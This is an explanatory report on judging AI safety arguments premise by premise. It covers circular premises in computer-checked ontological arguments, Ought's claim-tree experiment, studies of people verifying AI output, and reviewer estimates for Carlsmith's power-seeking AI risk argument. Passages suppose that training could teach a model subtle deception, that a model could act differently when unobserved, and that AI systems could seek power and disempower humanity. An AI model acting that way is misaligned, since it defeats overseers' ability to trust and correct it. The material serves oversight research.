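An obvious reply is that the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion. Rushby reports that the philosophers Eder and Ramharter argue this, because "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat." *Does the ontological argument beg the question*, from the Christian organisation Reasonable Faith, defends a different argument for God's existence in a similar way. That argument's premise is that a maximally great being is possible, and its conclusion is that such a being exists. The two are logically equivalent, but a person could believe the premise first and only later realise what it implies. The equivalence would then show that the argument is valid, not that it is circular.

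The reply is right that equivalence alone doesn't make a premise harmful. A premise is harmful when people have no good reason to believe it unless they already believe the conclusion. Some axioms of mathematics imply Fermat's Last Theorem, but this does no harm because people accept those axioms for reasons that have nothing to do with the theorem. Rushby also considers how well the premise hides the conclusion, and calls the disguise flimsy if a prover can get from the premise to "the other premises imply the conclusion" just by rearranging it and replacing terms with their definitions.

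By this standard, the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on why people believe it. If developers believe P3 because dozens of other models became honest under the same training, their reasons don't depend on M. If they believe it mainly because M seems honest, the argument is circular. A program would find no difference between the two cases, and neither would a judge who sees P3 without the evidence for it.

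Repairing an argument can also make it circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, David Lewis held that all ontological arguments are either invalid or question-begging (circular), and that many have two closely related readings, one invalid and the other question-begging. An AI system that keeps revising an argument until a solver accepts it could easily move from the invalid reading to the circular one.

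### Fewer premises can be harder premises

Asking a program for the smallest set of premises doesn't solve the problem, as the one-premise version of Anselm's ontological argument shows. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2011), in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument*, thought that a single premise would bring the question of soundness "into better focus". The premise is that if the conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived does not exist, then something greater than it can be conceived.

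In the logic they used, nothing can be greater than "the thing" unless there is exactly one such thing. If there isn't, the second half of the premise is false. If there is, the second half is still false, because nothing greater than the thing can be conceived. The premise can therefore be true only if its first half is also false, which means that the thing exists. The one remaining premise is equivalent to the conclusion. *Three Approaches to AI–Religion Research*, an article on computers and theology, also reports that the premise can be true only with the help of the conclusion.

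The reduction to one premise was also partly due to a mistranslation. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017) explain in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* that they had translated phrases like "the thing such that" badly for their theorem prover, Prover9. With a more faithful translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but it is not the argument they had meant to test.

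Gödel's argument became much shorter in a similar way. Benzmüller (2022), in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reduced Scott's five axioms to three:

- Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
- Any property that a positive property implies is positive.
- Being God-like is positive.

The proof takes only a few lines. If nothing had a positive property, that property would imply every property, including being different from oneself. Being different from oneself would then be positive, which contradicts the first axiom. So each positive property belongs to something, and because being God-like is a positive property, a God-like being exists. The same reasoning works in every possible world, so a God-like being necessarily exists.

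In some ways this version is easier to judge. It doesn't need the difficult definitions of essence and necessary existence, it uses a weaker logic, and it avoids modal collapse. But its axiom about implication is stronger than Scott's, which covers only properties that a positive property *necessarily* implies. If generosity is positive and every generous being happens to have been born on a Tuesday, the new axiom makes being born on a Tuesday positive.

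In Scott's system, Benzmüller could derive the stronger claim from God's existence. A God-like being has every positive property, so it also has whatever those properties imply. If an implied property weren't positive, its negation would be, and the being would have both, which is impossible. The shorter argument uses the same claim as a premise, so a judge who doesn't yet believe in a God-like being can't use that derivation as a reason to accept it.

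Rushby's strict test would flag a different axiom. If a God-like being exists, it has every positive property but isn't different from itself, so being different from oneself can't be positive. The conclusion therefore implies the first axiom, the one almost everybody would accept. A prover can show that premises are connected in this way, but not which of them a person should doubt.

*A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (Benzmüller, 2020) had already reduced the argument to a single axiom. It states that the properties implied by being God-like form a "filter", a collection that meets four mathematical conditions. Three of these hold automatically. The fourth is that being God-like doesn't imply the empty property (the property nothing has), which just means that something is God-like. Someone who counted premises would prefer this version to Scott's, although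 it assumes the conclusion almost word for word. Benzmüller called the simplifications "very far reaching, eventually too far" and, in the later paper, left it to philosophers and theologians to decide whether the simpler argument is more persuasive.

### Premises that need their context

Graydon's objection to judging premises in isolation applies even when no premise assumes the conclusion. His example is running times that engineers measured as if nothing could interrupt the program.

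How an argument uses a premise matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task took 6 milliseconds in tests and has to finish within 10. If a later step adds 3 milliseconds for interruptions, the total is 9 and the argument may be fine. If no step adds time for interruptions, and they can take 5 milliseconds, the task could miss its deadline. A judge who sees only the premise "the task takes 6 milliseconds" can't tell whether the argument accounts for interruptions.

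The premise could be reworded as "The task takes 6 milliseconds if nothing interrupts it", which is true in both cases. The solver would then reject an argument that never deals with interruptions, so authors have good reason to write such conditions into their premises. But somebody has to notice that the condition matters, and the easiest way is to look at how the argument uses the number.

Even when a premise is worded exactly, a judge may not foresee how it will be used. A judge could accept Gödel's axiom about combinations of positive properties without expecting Benzmüller's first proof to apply it to a combination of no properties. The proof uses a collection of properties that varies between possible worlds. In a world with a God-like being, the collection contains both being God-like and not being God-like, so nothing can have every property in it. In a world without one, the collection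 is empty, so everything has every property in it. Something therefore has every property in the collection exactly when no God-like being exists in that world.

Suppose there is a world without a God-like being. The collection is empty there, so all its members are trivially positive. The axiom then makes "no God-like being exists" positive too. That implies not being God-like, so not being God-like must also be positive. But being God-like is positive, and a property and its negation can't both be positive. So there is a God-like being in every world.

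A program could help judges by listing each premise with the cases to which the proof applies it. For a different purpose, Benzmüller wrote a program that reads finished proofs and checks the properties, propositions and sets of properties that they substitute into general statements. In the argument about M, the list would show that the proof applies P3 only to M. Judges could then assess whether P3 holds for M and consider other models only as evidence about M.

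A premise can be judged alone if seeing the rest of the argument would not change a careful judge's verdict on it. Researchers could measure this by showing some judges only the premise and others the whole argument, then comparing their verdicts on the premise. The results would probably vary with the kind of premise.

P1, the factual claim that M's developers penalised every detected deception, comes closest to passing, because an auditor can check the training records without knowing what the argument is for. But the auditor might find that the developers failed to penalise one detected deception in a thousand. P1 would then be strictly false, and whether that matters would depend on how much error P3 allows. An author could avoid this problem by stating the acceptable error rate in both premises.

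A judge can't evaluate P3, the causal claim, without also seeing the evidence for P2, because whether penalties make a model honest depends on what the overseers fail to detect. If they miss subtle deception, training could teach the model to deceive subtly. A judge who sees only P3 may also not realize it if no experiments support the claim.

P4, the claim that an honest model will not conceal dangerous plans, is partly a definition. An author can make it certain by defining "honest" broadly enough, but P3 then becomes harder to believe, as with the two senses of "honest" discussed earlier. A judge who approves P4 without seeing P3 has accepted a definition without knowing how much it weakens P3.

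The argument about M has no evaluative premise, but it would need one to support a decision. The author might add P5, "a model that will not conceal dangerous plans is safe enough to release", and conclude that M is safe enough to release. People can judge part of P5 alone, because they can decide how much risk they will accept before they read anything about M. They probably should, since otherwise they might adjust the standard to fit a model they already like. But P5 also implies that nothing else about M matters to whether it is safe enough to release. M could be entirely open about its plans and still carry them out, or cause an accident without planning anything. To judge that part of P5, people need to know which other dangers the developers have ruled out, which P1 to P4 don't cover.

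## Experiments on judging arguments in parts

People who judge premises one at a time see little of the surrounding argument, so the proposal depends on how well they can judge with so little context. The research organisation Ought tested this in 2020 with arguments about film reviews. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues, describes the test as a study of factored cognition, which divides a mental task into small parts for people who each see little of the rest.

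### Ought's film-review experiment

An expert working for Ought read a review from Roger Ebert's collection and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to think the claim was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims that supported it, and short quotations from the review that supported each subclaim. The expert argued for the claim even if it was false. A second expert read the review and added quotations meant to undermine each step.

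Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims between the claim and the quotations, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges read the claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given them. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total, and Ought collected 1,552 judgements of them, at least four per step.

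Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, it compared a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%. The table shows how much the results depend on the percentile and threshold. The first two rows include two trees that Ought left out of its depth-2 analysis.

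| What judges saw | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of the full tree (depth 2) | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |
| One step of the full tree (depth 2) | 25th, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 or 9 of 25 | 0.59 |
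| One step of the full tree (depth 2) | 50th, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.55 |

In the third row, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true (a precision of 0.91), though these were only 42% of all the true claims (the recall). However, Ought chose the settings in the first three rows after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. With the settings in the last two rows, accuracy fell to 0.59 and 0.55, while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 10 in the third row, compared with about 1.5 in the last two. The figure of 10 depends on a single false acceptance, and a second would have halved it.

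The best setting is also extremely strict. The first percentile is close to the lowest estimate any judge gave, so one sceptical judge could cause a whole argument to be rejected. If every step of a true tree had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be about 81%, and a true argument with thirty steps would pass about one time in 500.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim false. The judges sometimes all found a true claim obviously true, but they never all found a false one obviously false. Strong doubts were more informative. Nine false trees, but only one true tree, had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%. Rejecting those ten trees would have caught nine false claims but missed the other 16.

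Seeing some evidence clearly helped. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51. It is less clear whether dividing the argument helped. Ought could not say whether depth 2 was better than depth 1, and the comparison favoured depth 2, which received more than four times as many judgements. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text. No group of judges read the complete tree or the review, so the experiment doesn't compare judging an argument premise by premise with judging it as a whole.

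### Why false claims passed

Ought examined the errors under the middle setting, which used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Its discussion lists nine false acceptances, although the published accuracy implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were too complex. Seven of the nine had both problems.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together these sound convincing, but none of them gives the political statement as the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was about the film's artistic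 treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this missing link because rebuttals had to be quotations, and there was no passage to quote that would show it was missing.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions that one is a college graduate. Ought describes the problem with two probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review:

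P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only q can reason correctly and still accept S. The correction was often spread over a review of around 5,000 characters, but the rebuttal could include only 200 quoted characters.

Letting people gather their own evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

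Conceptual premises are especially open to this kind of error. Suppose a judge reads P3 (M's kind of training makes a model honest) along with three experiments in which trained models answered honestly. Even if all three are real and well described, the judge still has to notice that none of them tested a model that believed nobody was watching.

In the same setting, 12 true claims were also rejected. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer can show over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so, and no short quotation would make this clear. Similarly, a premise about training might rest on dozens of weak results, none of them convincing alone. A judge who saw only two or three of them would be wrong to reject the premise because those few were unconvincing.

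### Two tasks in one experiment

Ought's depth-2 judges assessed both claims given their subclaims and subclaims given quotations. The first task is judging an inference, which a proof checker can do once somebody has formalized the step. The second is more like judging a premise, and people would still have to do it. Each of the 49 trees had one inference step, and the other 158 of the 207 steps were about subclaims.

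The two false claims above show why the difference matters. In the China example, the mistake is in the inference. A solver would reject the argument until somebody added a bridging premise, such as "a reviewer who is glad that a film is spreading is glad that its political statement is spreading". People would then have to judge that premise. It is probably easier to doubt when it stands alone than when it is left unstated among four plausible subclaims, but Ought didn't test this. In the high-school example, the mistake is a misreading of the quotations, so a solver wouldn't help.

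Ought reported no separate accuracy for the two jobs, so its results don't show how much better the judges would have done if a program had handled the inferences. It released a dataset of the trees and judgements, but measuring the two accuracies fairly requires an answer key for each kind of step. The experts' own estimates of how likely each subclaim was could serve as the key for subclaims, but there is no key for inferences. A false claim may rest on a good inference from a false subclaim, so knowing that the claim is false doesn't show that the inference was bad. Somebody would have to go through the 49 inferences and decide which ones are good.

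Even the subclaim task is easier than judging P3 in one important way, because the review contained the answer and no document settles P3.

### When people check AI work in parts

Dividing AI work has helped people most clearly in programming. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers, including 11 experts, six of them olympiad medallists, repair programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Each program had failed at least one test. In 177 hours of work, the programmers repaired either the original programs or versions that a model had divided into small functions, each with a description of what it does. With divided programs, the share that passed every test after repair rose from 30% to 63.3% for non-experts and from 56.7% to 90% for experts. Non-experts with divided programs did about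 as well as experts with the originals. Nearly all the benefit was on hard problems.

How the model divided the program mattered too. Wen and colleagues scored each division by its "assistive value", the area under a curve of repair quality over time:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(t) dt

Here eval(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t, and T is the time limit. A division scores well if it helps people fix more of the program sooner. A model that had seen examples of people's repairs and comments produced better divisions than a fixed rule that gave every loop and "if" its own function. When people looked at two divisions and guessed which would help more, they were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4, given examples, was right 78.1% of the time. The author of a list of premises may be just as bad at predicting whether the list will help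 its judges, so it is worth measuring whether it does.

These programmers had large advantages over someone judging P3. They could see the whole program, run it, and count on there being a fault to find. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which are the main worry with persuasive AI arguments. The study is good evidence that a well-organised whole is easier to work on, but it provides little evidence about parts that people see in isolation.

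Dividing work may also make it feel easier to check without helping people check it much better. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), 18 people analysed data with three AI tools: an ordinary chat assistant and two that broke the work into steps or phases that people could edit. The researchers picked tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. Participants rated checking as significantly easier with the divided tools. Yet in 31 of 108 attempts across all three tools, they said they had finished while errors remained. They needed 13 hints about missed errors with the chat assistant, and 10 and 8 with the divided tools, a difference that could easily be chance in a study this small.

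*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary text, while others used one of three displays, which revealed the solution one step at a time, showed it as lines of simple code, or drew it as a graph. Accuracy rose from 73.5% with text to 80.6%, 82.5% and 85.6% with the other displays. The share of errors that students traced to the right step rose from 66.1% to between 79.3% and 85.2%. Students using these displays were also slightly faster, though not significantly so.

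But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than students scored with any of the displays. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how often students caught errors, and depend little on how often they rejected correct solutions. The better displays also had colour coding and a summary of the problem, which may have helped as much as the division into steps. Students could see the full problem and had every number they needed to check a step, but a list of premises about what training does to a model doesn't include everything people need to check them.

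Dividing questions into smaller ones has been less useful when they require knowledge that the checker lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, knew that it was usually but not always right, and did about 20 minutes of online research on each question. Half also got a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check the answer. For a translation into Lojban, the list might suggest looking up the exact meaning of each word that differed between the two options.

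The smaller questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. In the first of two waves, the group with the smaller questions did significantly worse. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Another ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. The smaller questions may have failed partly because of their quality, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

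More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have raised their confidence whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. The same could happen with a list of premises. A judge who confirms from the records that M's developers penalised every detected deception (P1), and then finds good tests of the overseers (P2), may start to trust the author and judge P3 less strictly. Giving each premise to a different person would prevent this, but the person judging P3 would then lack the context needed to judge it.

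### Splitting the work between people and AI

Two studies from 2026 gave people only the parts of a problem that a model was unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine subtasks, answer them, and rate its confidence in each answer. People then answered the subtasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers tried this on 191 questions about which the model was least confident.

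The results varied widely by type of question. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that needed a web search, 18 points on very hard academic questions and 25 points on questions about long texts. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, though there were only about 15 of these. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about people's judgement, because the system sent people only 0.5% of those subtasks. Unless they overrode many of the model's other answers, the model completed nearly all of the subtasks alone.

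Dividing the task made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The model that divided it based the subtasks on the topics of the conversations and left out the reason for reading them. If an AI was giving gardening advice in a suspicious way, the subtasks were about gardening, and none were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An AI-written list of premises could fail in the same way. If every premise was about a model's test results, people could judge them all correctly without considering whether the model was trying to look good on the tests.

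Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix this. They had Gemini first state the overall goal and explain why each subtask mattered to that goal. Gemini also filled in the answers where its confidence was high, and people could edit these and answer the rest. The study covered 3,957 questions related to AI safety, with 416 raters across all conditions. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three raters.

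Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% for people working alone to 64.5% with the divided task. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. So people agreed with Gemini more often, which helps on average if Gemini is usually right, but makes them much less useful as a check on it. When people had to recognise detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

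The study did not assign these conditions in a way that shows cause and effect, and on some tests Gemini had web search and the assistant did not. One likely reason for the fall is that, on a test of cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Anyone who asks people to judge an AI's premises should therefore leave the verdicts blank and hide the model's confidence in each premise until they have judged it.

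Both studies used paid online raters, who might do worse than specialists. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the fact that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease but have no idea what it is. In their method, each question has K possible answers, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether the one in their own field is right. If q is the share of rejected options that the AI had also avoided, the AI's accuracy is about

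(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.93, the AI is right about 80% of the time. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so at that accuracy, about three and a half times as many are needed for an equally precise estimate.

This supports the idea that narrow expertise can be useful, but it doesn't carry over very well to P3. The method estimates how often an AI is right over many questions, and can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also needs a complete list of possible answers, with a specialist for each. Nobody has such a list of the ways training could fail to make a model honest.

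### Beliefs and relevance

Psychologists have studied the more basic question of what people pay attention to when they evaluate an argument. Without prompting, people tend to ask whether the premises are true, but often don't ask whether the premises support the conclusion. In a 1996 study by Shaw, people who objected to arguments mostly questioned the truth of the premises, and seldom their support for the conclusion. Neuman, Glassner and Weinstock found in 2004 that people judged plausibility even when they were asked about the link between the premises and the conclusion.

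This is encouraging for the proposal, since a program would do the part people neglect and leave them the part that comes naturally. But people can pay attention to whether a premise is believable and still get it wrong. Many readers find P3 believable because it sounds like common sense that punishing deception produces honesty. Ought's judges also believed too much, even though they had a single claim to judge and were asked explicitly how likely it was.

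Another source of error is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal. The participants then rated the quality of a 75-word argument for each claim on a six-point scale. Half the arguments gave consistent evidence, and the other half included evidence against their own conclusions.

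Participants rated consistent arguments 0.68 points higher on average than inconsistent ones. Their own opinions had a larger effect, with ratings differing by about 1.2 points between people who thought a claim extremely false and people who thought it extremely true. The study found no sign that opinions mattered less for consistent arguments than for inconsistent ones. Comparing the sizes of the two effects is a little unfair, because the study covered the full range of opinion but only two levels of argument quality, and much worse arguments might have produced a larger gap. It can also be rational to let prior beliefs count, since someone with good reasons to think a conclusion false has some reason to suspect an argument for it.

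Judging premises separately might reduce the bias for P1, which an auditor can check without knowing the conclusion. It is much less likely to do so for P3, because alignment researchers already have opinions about whether training can make models honest. Asking them to judge P3 alone removes the influence of the conclusion but not of these opinions, which are about the premise itself. Ought's judges had no strong prior beliefs about the claims, so Ought's results may overstate how well experts would judge a premise on which they have already taken sides.

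People can also be better at judging relevance than the studies of objections suggest. When Schellens and colleagues (2017) had laypeople think aloud about arguments, most of the problems they raised were about whether the reasons were relevant and appropriate to the claim. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, 196 people with no training in argument theory rated 30 claims that some action would have some outcome. The researchers had written the supporting arguments to break one or another of nine standards for a good argument, and people were sensitive to seven. These claims are closer to P3 than most in psychology because they are also about what will cause what, but they concern everyday consequences, where ordinary experience is some guide.

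The difference probably comes from what the researchers asked people to do, and it matters for how to present a list of premises. Someone reading prose can sensibly object that a claim is beside the point, but that doesn't answer the question "is this premise true?" A judge may think that M's 500 honest test answers show nothing about its plans after release, but still has to mark as true the premise that M gave them. The objection now applies to the bridging premise, which links the answers to M's plans. If someone else judges the bridging premise, the first judge's doubt is lost unless the form has a place to write it down.

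## How people judged the premises of one AI-risk argument

Nobody has repeated Ought's experiment with arguments about AI, but more than thirty people have judged each premise of one such argument separately, and their figures are public. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together imply that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070.

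### The premises and the judges

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. The premises say that by 2070:

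1. **Timelines.** It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do a lot of harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
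5. **Disempowerment.** This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. Someone judging premise 5 has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then say how likely it is that things get much worse. Multiplying the six probabilities therefore gives the chance that all six premises are true, even if they aren't independent:

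P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar means "given".

Carlsmith's own probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. The result varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood, and between about 1% and 40% when low or high guesses were used for each premise. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

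Twelve invited reviewers gave their own estimates for the six premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions who work with the company Good Judgment, did the same. They first answered alone. Then they discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined, and everyone could update their answers until May 2023. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, recommended a contract of $231,000 for the review, which also covered some broader questions about AI.

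The table leaves out blank and ambiguous answers, as well as one invited reviewer who used three premises instead of six. The figures are several years old, and this report uses them as a record of how people judge premises, not as forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Range among superforecasters working alone | Range among invited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
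| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 5–92% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20–100% | 20–90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 5–100% | 0.1–80% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 0.001–100% | 10–95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0–70% | under 1% to 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.1–100% | under 0.1% to 98% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% | 0–15% | 0.00002–65% |

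### Where the judges disagreed

The answers on individual premises show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree, which the totals don't. The superforecasters' total was much lower than Carlsmith's, but they found the first three premises more likely overall. Those premises multiply to 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith, while the last three multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for Carlsmith. The biggest gap is on disempowerment, where their figure is an eighth of Carlsmith's. To understand the disagreement, it is therefore more useful to start with what would happen after a trillion-dollar accident than with how soon powerful AI will arrive.

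People can also agree on the total for quite different reasons, which asking only for the total would hide. Two invited reviewers, Wallace and an anonymous one, both put the overall risk at about 2%. Wallace gave the timelines premise a probability of only 10%, but thought high-impact failures 95% likely if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer gave the timelines premise 90% and the high-impact failures premise 10%. News that APS systems were about to arrive would have raised Wallace's total roughly tenfold and hardly changed the other reviewer's.

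But the list didn't separate everything people disagreed about. Premise 3 rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, but this idea isn't one of the six premises. In response to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel called instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. Garfinkel gave premise 3 a 15% chance, and Thorstad, who wanted a fuller argument for instrumental convergence, gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance.

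Nate Soares, the reviewer who used three premises, was at the other extreme. He gave 95% to a similar premise and more than 77% overall. Thorstad's paper on power-seeking theorems examines two such results in detail, one of which Soares co-authored. So these two reviewers disagreed about instrumental convergence, which a person filling in the six numbers never has to mention. Listing it as a separate premise would have shown this disagreement sooner.

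### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

The superforecasters' final answers multiply to 0.2%, but their median direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%. One possible explanation is the multiple-stage fallacy, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for splitting a claim into many stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a number that is too low.

This can happen when people judge a premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose a judge thinks the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI. Each of six bad steps has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. But once the first bad step has happened, the world is 90% likely to be incompetent, so the judge should expect the other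 steps to follow. The correct chance of all six is 27%.

People may also be reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ for the whole argument, whatever it is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates also gave a lower probability when there were more premises. They multiplied to 77% for a three-premise version, while quick estimates for all six multiplied to 69%.

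A product can also be too low because the conclusion could come true in some other way. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland, another invited reviewer, put the probability of all six premises being true at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%.

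The gap between 0.2% and 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the individual forecasters' products. In the first round, when the superforecasters worked alone, the product of the medians was 0.9% and the median overall answer was 0.3%, so the gap ran in the opposite direction.

Individual answers are a better guide. The survey explained the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked the superforecasters whether the product of their six answers differed much from the overall figure they would have given directly. For 13 of the 21, the two figures closely matched. Three gave a clearly higher overall figure, one gave a lower one, and the other four entries are too vague or mixed to compare. Kokotajlo, an invited reviewer who had raised the fallacy as a concern, gave answers that multiply to 44% but an overall figure of 65%.

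One of the three superforecasters with higher overall figures gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, and 5% for the argument as a whole. The six answers multiply to 0.007%, about 1/700 of the 5% given for the whole argument. The numbers make sense if this person estimated the probability of each event without assuming the earlier premises were true. Critics worry about this error, and asking for six numbers does little to prevent it.

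It is unclear whether the 13 people whose figures match had no bias or just multiplied their premise estimates to get the total. A proper test would ask some people only for the total and others only for the premises. Reluctance to give extreme numbers doesn't seem to explain the low totals, since seven of the 21 put the chance of disempowerment at 1% or less.

### The case for splitting it anyway

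Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some claims need many things to be true. Carlsmith's example, in reply to Soares, is the prediction that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who judged this prediction without thinking about its parts could easily overestimate its probability.

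Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in choosing the premises well, and that a hidden factor affecting several premises should become a premise itself. Soares had traced the fallacy to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump. Carlsmith suggests that if Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked about that directly. Following the same advice, the judge in the invented example above would first ask whether the world is competent, then estimate the remaining steps separately for each answer, and would easily reach 27%.

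As a check, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because Carlsmith tried to keep the versions consistent.

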